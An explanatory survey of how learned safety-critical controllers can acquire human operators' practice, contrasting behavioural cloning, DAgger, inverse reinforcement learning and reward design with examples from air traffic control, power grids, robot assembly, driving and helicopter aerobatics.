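# Teaching safety-critical controllers the working practice of human operators

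## What operational practice is and how a controller can learn it

In engineering, a controller is anything that steers a system by repeatedly taking measurements and choosing an action. Control is safety-critical when a wrong action can kill people or wreck something expensive, as in air traffic, power grids, reactors, chemical plants and cars. Trained human operators still make many of the decisions in these systems. They work partly from manuals and partly from habits, margins and judgement that no manual sets out in full. Researchers are now building learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of hand-written code, and a good deal of that research concerns how to teach them the operators' way of working.

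Air traffic control is a convenient place to see the problem, because the written rule is short and the practice around it is long. It is also a job that people still do by hand. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that existing tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts, while no system in operation makes the decisions. (Aviation calls the person a controller too. "Air traffic controller" means the human being, and "controller" alone means the machine.)

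### Two aircraft and a control loop

Two aircraft whose routes cross must stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An air traffic controller watches them on radar and radios the pilots instructions, called clearances, to fly particular headings and levels. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) turned a simplified version of this job, with both aircraft at the same level, into a machine-learning problem.

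Every six seconds, the interval between UK radar updates, a simulator sends the controller an observation of two aircraft. The observation consists of ten numbers, including the turn each aircraft needs to reach its next route point, how far each is from the centre of its route, and the distance between them. The controller then chooses one of five actions, which are to do nothing or to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. It chooses using a rule called its policy, which here is a small neural network. The simulator moves the aircraft on by six seconds and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the controller is doing. A run lasts 300 rounds, or half an hour of flying.

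A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and did in the controller's place. Operators produce this kind of material during ordinary training. NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, logs the clearances that its trainees issue in simulator exercises. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* used those logs to check that its simulator moved aircraft in the same way as the training college's.

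Demonstrations and rewards are used for different kinds of learning. Supervised learning fits a function to examples labelled with the right answers. Given recorded pairs of observation o and action a, it looks for the policy π that makes the operator's recorded actions most probable, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over the recordings. The policy's output during training does not affect the next example.

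Reinforcement learning has no answer key. The policy acts, the simulator returns rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Carvell and De Ath's group set γ to 0.99, so a penalty five minutes ahead (50 rounds) still counts for about 60% of its face value. Each action also changes what the controller meets next, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

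Supervised learning needs someone who already does the job, and the controller learns that person's way of working along with their results. Reinforcement learning needs a score and an environment where the controller can fail safely. The controller then learns a particular way of working only to the extent that the score or the training environment rewards it.

### The written minimum and the taught practice

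The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Radar Control* (2009), a training guide to near-collisions, gives the standard minimum separation between aircraft as 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, with 3 nautical miles allowed where the surveillance equipment is good enough. The Authority's rulebook for air traffic controllers, *CAP 493* (2025), requires them to increase the separation when a pilot asks, when the regulator directs it, or when they consider it necessary, so the decision depends partly on their own judgment.

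Instructors on the NATS basic course teach trainees to keep aircraft the required distance apart and to try to make sure they will stay that far apart without further instructions, according to a study of the course by Carvell and colleagues. This method, called ensured separation, is stricter than the minimum requirement. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the path of another. An air traffic controller could clear it all the way up, planning to turn it out of the way a minute later. Instructors teach trainees to clear it instead to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and leave the rest of the climb for later. If the later call never comes, the climbing aircraft levels off and the two pass safely.

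Air traffic controllers have good reasons for this caution. A radar that turns ten times a minute shows each aircraft where it was up to six seconds ago. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide, an aircraft at 420 knots covers about three quarters of a mile in that time, and a fast climber gains 300 feet. Missing one update doubles both errors. Two such aircraft flying head-on close at 840 knots, so they cover the 5 miles between them in about 21 seconds, which is three or four updates. The guide concludes that instructions given in reaction come too late, and that air traffic controllers have to arrange the traffic in advance. Radios also fail. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) points out that air traffic controllers should choose clearances that would not lead to a collision even if they lost contact with the pilot, so an exercise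 without a collision is not necessarily a success.

A procedure is the written instruction for a task. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization's Document 4444 sets out both the steps and the wording of radio exchanges, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. Operational practice is what operators actually do, including the margins and habits that the procedure leaves open. *Basic Controller Techniques*, a guide to steering aircraft by headings, gives an example. When two aircraft are 6 miles apart and the required minimum is 5, an air traffic controller may still tell both crews to continue on their present headings to make an unexpected turn less likely.

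Best practice is the part of operational practice that competent judges in the trade treat as the standard. Ensured separation is one example, since instructors teach it and mark trainees on it. Plenty of operational practice falls short of that standard because people also take shortcuts.

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can show but cannot fully state. The term is easy to overuse. Ensured separation, for example, is not tacit, because it can be stated in a sentence and instructors do so every year. Recovering from a near-collision seems a better candidate. The pilots' rule for a head-on meeting is that each aircraft turns right. In its guide, the UK Civil Aviation Authority asks how near to head-on counts as "approximately", what to do if the tracks are offset so that two right turns make the paths cross, and how big the turn should be. It concludes that nobody can tell an air traffic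 controller exactly how to react to any particular collision risk, because the geometry varies too much, and it recommends practice on scenarios drawn from past incidents. This shows that the skill is too long to write down, but the guide does not establish that it is impossible to put into words.

### What a reward for the minimum leaves out

Suppose a controller's reward is −1 whenever the two aircraft are closer than the minimum and 0 otherwise. Clearing the climbing aircraft straight through and turning it just in time scores 0, but so does stopping it 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, so training does not favour the safer plan. If the designer adds a sensible bonus for reaching cruising level quickly, training favours the riskier plan.

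A realistic simulator would penalise the gamble only as often as radio calls fail. If the call failed for one clearance in ten thousand, the average penalty would be a ten-thousandth of the full one, and a modest bonus for speed would outweigh it. The designer can make failures more frequent in the simulator or the penalty enormous, but by then the designer has recognised the practice and is putting it in deliberately.

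Carvell and colleagues raise this complaint in their action-stacking paper against an earlier and otherwise realistic design by Vouros and colleagues, which penalised only actual losses of separation. Such a reward, they argue, admits solutions that would count as extremely unsafe in real operations. Their own safety reward looks ahead. With d for the present distance between the aircraft and m for the closest distance a forecast predicts, both in nautical miles, it is

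r = (d/150 − 1) · exp(−(m/5)²)

for any d below 150, and zero beyond. Put the aircraft 60 miles apart. If the forecast has them meeting exactly, the reward is −0.60. If they would pass 5 miles apart it is −0.22, and at 10 miles it is about −0.01. The penalty arrives minutes before anything has gone wrong and disappears once the controller has given a clearance that solves the problem.

This is much closer to what instructors teach, but it is still an approximation because the formula relies on a single forecast. Assessors consider separation ensured only if it would also hold in different winds and with pilots who respond slowly, which is why two prototype agents that never lost separation could still receive an unsatisfactory grade for safety.

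In 100 half-hour test runs with two aircraft, the controller with five actions lost separation once, and a comparison controller with 37 possible actions lost it nine times. Each had trained for more than 30 million steps with the same forward-looking reward. The comparison supports the paper's claim that a small set of actions is easier to learn with, but it provides little evidence about the reward, since nobody trained a third controller on the bare separation minimum. One loss in 100 runs also falls far short of an operational standard, because separation minima exist to make a collision "almost inconceivable", in the regulator's phrase.

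The evidence is clearer for a more modest habit, brevity. Air traffic controllers try to say as little as they can, because pilots and radio frequencies can handle only so much, and *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of their working life, lists this "orderliness" among the aims of the job. When the action-stacking team rewarded an automated controller only for following the route and leaving the sector correctly, it issued an average of 113 instructions per run, many of them small turns left and then right again. A penalty for issuing an instruction within a minute of the last one cut that to 14.5. Merging consecutive turns into one ("turn right 70 degrees" in place of seven separate turns) brought it to 7.2. The first controller did what it was rewarded for, and it learned brevity after designers who knew about the habit wrote it into the reward, a technique called reward shaping.

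Even then, the habit was easily lost. When the task also included collision avoidance, the same method produced a controller that averaged 81 instructions per run.

### Why trial and error is not enough

A safety-critical controller cannot be left to learn from its mistakes on the job. The thirty million six-second steps mentioned above amount to nearly six years of traffic, and early in that period the policy does little better than guess. A server can simulate those years in about 60 hours, but no regulator would permit the same training over a real country, where a wrong guess could kill several hundred people.

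Failures are also rare. Recordings of competent operators contain very few near-collisions, so they show little about how to get out of one. Rarity makes testing hard too, because a controller can run for many ordinary days without meeting a case that would show whether its practice is sound or it has just been lucky. Its knowledge of such cases has to come from the operators, the designers or a simulator, and researchers disagree about which to rely on.

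### Four positions

- Copy the operator. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to demonstrations by supervised learning, and its advocates expect habits that nobody wrote down to come across with everything else, since they are there in the recorded actions.  
  It needs no reward, and so nobody has to say what good work consists of.

- Infer the operator's purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from an operator's choices to a reward that would explain them, and constraint inference looks for the states and actions the operator treats as forbidden. The hope is that a purpose will carry over to situations where there is no recorded action to copy.

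- Write the practice down. Engineers and experienced operators state the practice as explicit rules and build them into the controller or into a shield, a separate component that replaces any action that would break a rule. People who favour this want something that an inspector can read before the system goes live.

- Train for results, with human data as a restraint. The controller learns by reinforcement and pays a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, which is a policy fitted to human data. Designers who take this route want room to do better than the operators without ending up with behaviour that no operator would recognise.

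Real systems often combine these approaches, and much of the argument is about which should take precedence when they conflict. The answer depends on four questions. Can unspoken skill be captured, whether from recordings or by asking the people who have it? Is operators' practice the right standard, given that it includes bad habits as well as good ones? How do professionals judge a machine that works as they do, and does the resemblance justify more trust than its results alone would? Are the resulting controllers safer in service, where the rare cases that matter most are also the hardest to count?

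## The case for copying what operators do

The argument for copying operators starts from the fact that skilled people can often do more than they can explain. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives the example of dockside cranes, which carry containers on a swinging rope. A beginner slows the trolley and waits for the swinging to die down. An experienced driver sets off, slows to let the load swing ahead, then speeds up to catch it just above the target, where it arrives almost still. Some drivers do this far better than their colleagues, and better than automatic systems, but cannot say how. Sammut proposes recording them at work and having a computer find the rules, instead of asking the drivers to explain them.

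Copying operators also avoids the need to choose a reward, because their recorded actions already reflect the trade-offs they made. Choosing a reward is hard. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai found in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that teams training power-grid controllers by reinforcement learning have disagreed widely about what to reward. Several rewarded spare capacity on the lines. One gave a point for every time step without a blackout, and another added up four terms with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3.

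### Telling against showing

Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes an experiment that compared writing a controller by hand with learning one from recordings of an operator. Eight students learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, while also bringing the cart to the middle of its track. They saw only four moving bars, and nobody told them what the bars stood for. Two students who had managed the task at least once then spent about a week trying to write programs that would do what they did. Their programs were typically 30 lines long, and none completed the task. Later, one of the two gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own control. It produced several controllers that worked, most much shorter than what he had written by hand.

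The comparison makes the recordings look somewhat better than they should. By the time the student made them, he knew that the bars were a cart and a pole, was watching an animation of them, and was driving with special care to give a clean lesson. The task also has a textbook solution that fits on one line of code. So the experiment shows that these operators could not write their skill down, but not that nobody could have. Still, Bratko reports that when crane operators described their technique for a novice or a programmer, attempts to turn the descriptions into working programs always failed.

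A second result is more awkward for the advocates, because the student's clone balanced the pole well but did not drive the way he did. He typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone changed direction about five times as often, and its behaviour looked more like the textbook controller's than like his.

Bratko got closer to the student's method by giving the learning program less information: only whether each quantity was negative, zero or positive, and the direction of the previous push. The program found a rule to keep pushing left while the pole rotates left and then swings back, until it is roughly upright, and to do the mirror image on the right. A person can read this rule and try it, but it doesn't specify exactly when to switch direction, and the timing of the switch is what moves the cart along the track.

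### Learning to fly

Donald Michie, the computer scientist who named behavioural cloning in 1993, had worked on pole balancing with R. A. Chambers in the 1960s. Sammut dates the first demonstration of cloning to 1990, when Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie applied it to the same task. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) then applied it to aircraft.

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator, using a mouse and keyboard. They took off, levelled out at 2,000 feet, turned towards a landmark, turned back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged 20 variables, including the aircraft's angles and their rates of change, its airspeed, its position relative to the runway, and the settings of the stick, thrust and flaps. The 90 flights produced about 90,000 of these records.

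It was hard from the start to match each action to what prompted it, because a pilot may be responding to something seen earlier or expected shortly, and the log does not record which. The researchers paired each action with the simulator's state a fixed time earlier, and built the same delay into the finished autopilot.

They then used a standard program to build decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no questions that end in an action. Each person got a separate set because people fly differently. One holds height with the throttle, for example, and another by nudging the nose up and down. Each set had four trees, one per control, for each of the seven stages of the flight. One pilot's take-off tree was very short: it held the stick level if the nose was more than 4 degrees up, and pulled back hard if the nose was lower and the aircraft was moving. Because of the delay, the nose ended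 up at about 11 degrees, close to where the pilot usually put it. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled the nose up according to how steep the bank was. Together they flew a coordinated turn, although neither tree referred to the other.

The autopilots completed the flight plan. But the researchers had told the pilots what the seven stages were, and had handwritten the code that signalled to the autopilot when one stage ended and the next began. The trees learned how to carry out each manoeuvre, while the sequence came from people who could state it explicitly.

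Urbančič and Bratko did not divide the task into stages when they cloned operators of a simulated container crane in 1994. According to Sammut, twelve volunteers learned to drive the crane. Six saw a picture of it, and the other six saw only instruments showing values such as its position and rope angle, and were not told it was a crane. Both groups did equally well, which Sammut takes as evidence that the skill does not depend on reasoning about physics. Twelve people is a small sample, but the result fits the drivers' inability to explain how they did it. The clones controlled the crane successfully, using trees that ended in a number (how hard to push) instead of a category.

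In another early example, from a telephone factory, Kerr and Kibira recorded a human scheduler moving workers between stations on a simulated assembly line. They built trees from 200 shifts and tested them on 25 more. Sammut reports that the clone got clearly more telephones through the line than a scheduler based on conventional optimisation, and did at least as well as the person it copied.

### Better than the teacher, within limits

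Several of these clones outperformed the people who had trained them, which researchers call the clean-up effect. Human recordings contain slips and corrections that follow a lapse of attention. These tend to be irregular, and tree-building programs routinely remove branches that rest on only a few irregular examples, a step called pruning. The remaining branches reflect what the operator does consistently. Sammut and colleagues found that the pruned autopilots flew very smoothly.

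That would be attractive in a safety-critical system, since a copy without the operator's lapses might be safer than the operator. But Bratko reports only that researchers have seen the effect "occasionally" in every domain they tried, and gives no rate. Sammut and colleagues also selected their clones by testing them on the same flight they were meant to perform, pruning the trees until the autopilot could no longer fly the plan and keeping the smallest version that still could. And pruning removes only mistakes that vary, so if an operator takes the same shortcut every time, the program can't distinguish that habit from skill.

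The smooth flight and crane clones also could not cope with much change in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Sammut explains this with the example of level flight. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the recording contains few examples of correcting a wrong height. In 1994 Arentz added turbulence to the simulator, so the pilots had to make corrections all the time. Clones trained on those recordings handled variation much better. The factory scheduler may have coped better for a similar reason, because breakdowns and absences are an ordinary part of a scheduler's day.

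Bratko also complains that the method was unreliable in another way, because nobody could predict whether it would produce a working clone from a given set of recordings.

### How small errors compound

Arentz's turbulence treated a problem that later researchers put into mathematical form. Write ℓ(s, π) for the penalty a policy π receives when it disagrees with the operator in situation s. For a policy that outputs probabilities, ℓ can be the −log π(a | o) of ordinary supervised learning. Behavioural cloning chooses the policy that minimises the average loss

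E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the situations the operator reached.

In service, however, the situations come from the policy's own actions. What matters then is

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the situations π itself reaches.

The second average cannot be computed from a fixed set of recordings, because every change to π also changes the situations that arise. The mismatch between the recorded situations and those the clone encounters is called covariate shift. A clone that drifts half a mile off its route is somewhere the operator seldom went, so its next action is closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further off.

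Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the operator with probability e in the situations the operator reached. If J is the total expected cost, then

J(clone) ≤ J(operator) + T²e.

The square arises because the clone makes about Te first slips over T steps, and each slip can spoil everything that follows, which is up to T steps. At one decision every six seconds, 20 minutes of air traffic control is T = 200 steps. Over that period, a clone that agrees with its teacher 999 times in 1,000 (e = 0.001) can incur an extra penalty of up to 200² × 0.001 = 40, out of a possible 200.

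That is a ceiling. Many tasks will stay well below it, but some come close. One example is a task in which each answer builds on the one before, so a slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for such a case gives about 18 expected wrong answers at the same T and e, compared with 0.2 if the correct previous answer were supplied at every step. A high score on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will perform, because it measures e only in situations the operator encountered. Only a closed-loop test, in which the controller's own actions affect what it faces next, measures how it performs outside those situations.

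Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then runs the system, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation the clone got into. These answers join the original recordings, a new clone learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the clones satisfies

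J(clone) ≤ J(operator) + uTe + a constant.

u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the example above gives 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 before adding the constant. The constant does not shrink as e does, so on a task this short it could easily be the larger of the two terms.

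The two figures also rest on different values of e. In the second bound, e is the error of the best available policy over all the situations the successive clones reached. That error may be harder to keep at one in a thousand, particularly if the expert relies on something the log leaves out. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and unlimited recordings in each round. A version for limited data needs more rounds. Most importantly, the expert must be able to answer in any situation the clone gets into.

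For safety-critical work, the important quantity is u. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the guarantee is useful. If one wrong clearance can lead to a collision that nobody could prevent, u may be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. Ensured separation also seems useful here, because an air traffic controller who always leaves aircraft on safe paths leaves time for somebody else to correct the next mistake.

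### Making up the mistakes

DAgger requires an imperfect controller to run the system while an expert watches, which few people would try with cars on a public road. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to get the same benefit from recordings alone. They worked with Waymo, the self-driving car company, and had 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Their network received a view from above, with the road drawn as a map and other road users as boxes, and produced a path for the car to follow.

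Pure imitation was not good enough even with that much data. On a narrow street, the network would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it when it could have edged past. It also learned shortcuts. A driver stopping for a stop sign was usually already slowing down a moment earlier, and the network's input included the car's recent movement. The network could therefore learn to brake only when the car was already braking, and a car driven that way never starts to brake. Hiding the past movement in half of the training examples forced the network to rely on the road instead.

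The team taught the network to recover from mistakes by adding invented ones to its training data. They took a recorded path, shifted the car at its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from there back to where the driver had been heading. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve. Some of the invented paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and the team added loss terms that penalised such events directly, for instance by measuring how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other objects on the road.

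With these changes the network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues thought that merging, where drivers react to one another, might still require reinforcement learning.

ChauffeurNet is now mainly of historical interest as a driving system, but it shows that copying in practice tends to need additions from designers. The recordings supplied the ordinary driving, while the network's response to trouble depended on what its designers thought good driving was. No driver drove its recovery curves, which are an engineer's idea of how to get back into lane, and the collision penalty is in effect a written rule. Arentz's pilots, by contrast, flew through turbulence and made their own corrections.

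### Letting the operator take over

The operator can also take over while the controller is learning. With DAgger, people have to judge actions they are not carrying out, which is awkward when they know the skill by feel. During a takeover, they do the job themselves for a few seconds, and the system records it.

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (*SHaRe-RL*, 2025) used takeovers to teach a robot arm to plug in industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of clearance. An operator first demonstrated the task 20 times with a hand-held controller. The robot then practised for three hours, and the operator could take over its movements by holding down a button. The learning algorithm drew equally on the demonstrations and on experience from practice. The operator could also deliberately steer the robot into rare failures so that it would learn to recover. Hand-written routines handled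 the approach and the other predictable stages. A force limit, which settled at 5 newtons on contact, kept failed attempts from breaking anything.

SHaRe-RL combines imitation with a reward, which the robot received when a classifier, trained on 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful examples, labelled the connector as in place. The team therefore trained several versions with parts of the method missing, and tested each on 20 attempts without human help.

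| Training | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, takeovers and reward | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Demonstrations and takeovers, no reward | 80% | 7.4 s |
| Demonstrations and reward, no takeovers | 45% | 7.5 s |
| Reward only | 35% | 7.9 s |
| Human operator | 100% | 4.5 s |

Without takeovers, the success rate after the same three hours was 45% instead of 100%. With them, the operator stepped in less often as training went on, and not at all by the end. The imitation-only version improved quickly and then levelled off near the quality of its demonstrations. Stranghöner and colleagues noticed that people using the hand controller tended to line up one axis at a time, which lengthens the path, while the version with a reward learned to move along several axes at once. The clean-up effect does not remove this kind of habit, because the operators did it consistently.

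These tests were small, with only two training runs per method, and a robot that fails one time in ten would still complete 20 attempts without a failure about 12% of the time. Mistakes also had minor consequences. A misaligned connector under a force limit wastes only a few seconds, so an operator can let the robot make the mistake and then show it how to recover. For aircraft or reactors, this training would have to take place in a simulator, and would be only as good as the simulator's model of what happens after a mistake.

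### Who is the expert?

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using a person as the expert in a racing game and a planning program as the expert in Super Mario Bros. The algorithm works the same way in both cases, but only the racing game involved learning from human practice. In safety-critical fields, people can miss this difference when both kinds of source are called "experts".

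Power grids are the clearest example. When a line is close to overloading, an operator can sometimes relieve it by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation, which reroutes the current at almost no cost. Van der Sar and colleagues surveyed 22 published controllers for this task. Eight used imitation learning, always behavioural cloning, and the expert they copied was always a search program that simulates the available actions and picks one that keeps line loads low. Five then used the cloned controller as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

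According to the same survey, simulation takes so much computation that human grid operators often rely on experience in real time. The clones have instead learned a fast approximation of a slow search, which is useful but does not pass on any of the operators' knowledge.

Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, show how far this kind of copying can go. Their test grid has 118 substations and 186 lines. Their expert does nothing until a line passes 90% of its capacity. It then simulates 2,030 possible actions one step ahead and chooses the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. Ordinary cloning keeps only that choice, a so-called hard label. The researchers kept the results for all the other actions too. If ρ(a) is the highest line load after action a, as a fraction of capacity, the clone's target is a probability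 proportional to

exp((1 − ρ(a)) / 0.01).

An action that leaves the worst line at 85% gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that leaves it at 86%, and nearly 150 times the weight of one that leaves it at 90%. The clone can learn from these soft labels that several actions would have worked.

On this test, doing nothing scores 0 and keeping the grid running through every one-week scenario scores 80, with up to 20 more points for low losses and costs. The search program scored 37.9. A clone trained on hard labels scored practically the same, 38.3, and a clone trained on soft labels scored 43.8. Adding a check, before each action, that the grid would also survive the loss of any one line raised that to 44.4. The paper's headline claim of a 17% improvement over the search program is based on this last version, so a little of the improvement comes from the extra check. None of these clones acts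 on imitation alone. Each one ranks the possible actions, simulates them in that order and carries out only one that passes. Even the best clone kept the grid running for a median of only about four and a half days out of seven.

Here too the student beats its teacher, but the mechanism differs from the clean-up effect and does not carry over to people. The search program had worked out how good every alternative was, and Hassouna and colleagues recovered that information, which the program would otherwise have thrown away. A log of a human shift records one action at a time and no scores for the other 2,029, much like the hard labels that brought almost no gain. Grid operators themselves contributed only 30 of the experiment's 2,030 actions, which were picked by RTE, the French grid company. The other 2,000 came from the winner of an earlier competition.

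## The case for inferring what operators are protecting

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to estimate the scores that a shift log leaves out. It searches for a reward that would make the operator's choices sensible, then trains a controller on that reward in the usual way.

The argument for inferring what operators are protecting is that the purpose of an action often still applies when the action itself no longer fits. An air traffic controller may stop a climb at 31,000 feet because another aircraft is crossing at 32,000. If the other aircraft is at a different level tomorrow, stopping at 31,000 may be useless or dangerous, but staying 1,000 feet clear of it will still be right. A system trained only to copy actions might learn this general pattern from enough examples, but its training doesn't require it to.

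*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the same point about highway driving, where replaying a recorded path would not work because the traffic is different each time. It notes that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

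Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the basic problem, which is to take the behaviour of someone who acts optimally and find the reward they are optimising. Take a candidate reward that depends only on the situation, and write V(s) for the total discounted reward the operator can expect from situation s onwards. If the candidate is right, the operator's chosen action a* must lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as any other action a would:

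E[V(s′) | s, a*] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a] for every s and a.

Each observed choice rules out some rewards, but many always remain. A reward of zero everywhere, which represents total indifference, fits any behaviour because it makes V zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which a standard linear program can find. This produces a usable answer, but the operator's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the other rewards that fit.

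The remaining rewards can lead to different decisions when conditions change. An operator who stops a climb early may be guarding against a lost radio call, or may just want fewer moving aircraft to watch. Either purpose would explain the log. If a more reliable link replaced the radio, an operator with the first purpose could allow more direct climbs, while one with the second would still have reason to stop them early.

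More varied evidence helps, because a reward that fits one task by accident is likely to fail in another. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an arrangement in which a machine does a series of tasks for a person and receives a new demonstration each time it acts worse than the person would have. It is hard to say how much variety is enough. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues wrote in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that little was known about which decision problems allow anyone to identify the reward, or whether any do.

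### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way around this ambiguity for a controller that stays in the setting where it learned. The designer first lists features φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1 describing what might matter in a situation, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit anything. The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a policy π, let

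µ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

be the expected discounted total of each feature over a run. The policy's expected reward is then w·µ(π), so a controller whose feature totals match the expert's earns as much as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for such a match as follows:

1. Estimate µ for the expert from the demonstrations, and compute it for an arbitrary starting policy.
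2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or have the controller choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average close to the expert's.

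In the paper's driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, several of them deliberately bad. For example, the "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned controllers reproduced all five styles. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

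Another of the five drivers stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The weights of the controller that learned from this driver gave collisions a small reward (0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane), even though the driver was indifferent to them. The controller still drove like its teacher, which is all the theory guarantees. But the argument that purposes carry over to new circumstances depends on the weights being right, because an error that is harmless on the practice road may matter on another.

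The method also can't discover anything the designer left off the list of features. Suppose the list for air traffic control includes the present distance between two aircraft, but not whether they would stay apart without further instructions. No choice of weights will then express ensured separation. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss from an incomplete list is at most proportional to the largest error it causes in the reward for any one situation. This limits the harm from small omissions, but the missing feature may be the one that matters in an emergency.

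### Allowing for imperfect choices

Real operators do not always choose the best action, and sometimes only a trivial reward, such as zero everywhere, makes all their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made better choices more likely instead of certain. If ζ is a complete path, f(ζ) its feature totals and θ the weights, then

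P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all the available paths so that the probabilities sum to 1. A path worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Training adjusts θ until the feature totals the model predicts equal those in the demonstrations. Many distributions would satisfy that condition. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features.

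The researchers tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. The model then predicted the route for each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination. On average, the prediction matched the driver's route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. In nearly half of the trips, more than a tenth of the distance didn't match. The inferred preferences carried over to new trips, though these were by the same drivers in the same city.

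The formula relies on actions having predictable results, as when a taxi driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. For outcomes that depend partly on chance, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on what people choose. This is a poor assumption for ensured separation, where the possibility of an unlikely radio failure shapes the whole plan. A later method called maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in a primer, does not need that approximation.

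The formula also assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. A habitual shortcut does not fit these assumptions, so the model will treat it as something the operator wants. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a mathematical framework for determining exactly which wrong assumptions about behaviour each standard model can tolerate.

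### What a helicopter pilot was trying to do

Researchers at Stanford University applied these ideas to a radio-controlled helicopter about four feet long. According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, their expert pilot, Garett Oku, could perform aerobatics with a helicopter he had never seen before. A memorised sequence of stick movements would not let him do that, since helicopters differ in how they respond. He seems to have known what each manoeuvre should look like and worked out the controls as he went.

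Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter to help them find a model of how it responds and a reward. They used these to produce the first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls on a real radio-controlled helicopter, and also flew two "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre.

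Harder manoeuvres needed a target path, which no single recording provided because even an expert's attempts vary. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) treated several flights as imperfect attempts at the same intended path and estimated that path from all of them. As *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* explains, they also used the demonstrations to learn a model of the helicopter and set the reward, then improved the model with data from the autonomous flights. The resulting controllers flew loops, landings without engine power and complete airshows. The team judged them as good as the expert pilot, and often better.

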